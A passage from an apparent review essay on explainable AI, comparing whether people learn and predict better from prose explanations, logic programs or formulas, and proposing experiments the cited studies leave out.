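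Both explanations were in prose, and Ai and colleagues attribute the difference to length. The experts' text was brief and concentrated on the main rule, while the models' text was well organized but wordy. The judges didn't mark the models' text down for the extra effort it takes to read. The study shows that language models can rate prose highly even when it doesn't help people, but it didn't measure participants' confidence, so it can't show whether they were fooled. Formal media can also meet Michie's standard. Ai and colleagues recount that in the first experiment to meet it, people learned from the logic programs themselves.

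People can also understand an explanation and still predict badly because the explanation is wrong. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants judge whether a text about an agent is reasonable and helpful, and predict the agent's next move. The method first distils the agent's behaviour into decision trees, which were only 78% and 75% accurate in two of the settings. The driving study did not have this problem because every version of its rule was exact.

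### Comparisons these studies leave out

None of these experiments gave people an equation. The driving study comes closest to a fair comparison of words with code, but its rule came from a person rather than a trained network, and the rule was small enough to fit in a tree with seven questions. A law with continuous quantities could give different results. For example, the formula for the tanh function from FIND gives exact outputs, while the verbal description makes the overall shape obvious, so a fair experiment would have to ask about both the outputs and the shape.

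Some of the materials for such experiments already exist. Becker and colleagues have the same strategy as a formula in temporal logic and as an English instruction, but they tested only the English on people. Schut and colleagues could give their verbal description of a concept to one group of strong players, the example positions to a second, and both to a third, while a fourth group studies unrelated positions.

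The participants also had to work through the rules by reading them. In practice, a person with a program can run it, and a person with an unfamiliar formula can ask a language model to explain it. If participants could run the program, they would get its exact prediction every time, so experimenters would have to test something else, such as whether people notice when the rule doesn't apply or can adapt it to a new case. They could also take the rule away and test people again weeks later. In an earlier version of the driving study, *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023), Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest that people might come to prefer a different form after using it for longer. Their participants spent about 18 minutes on the whole task.
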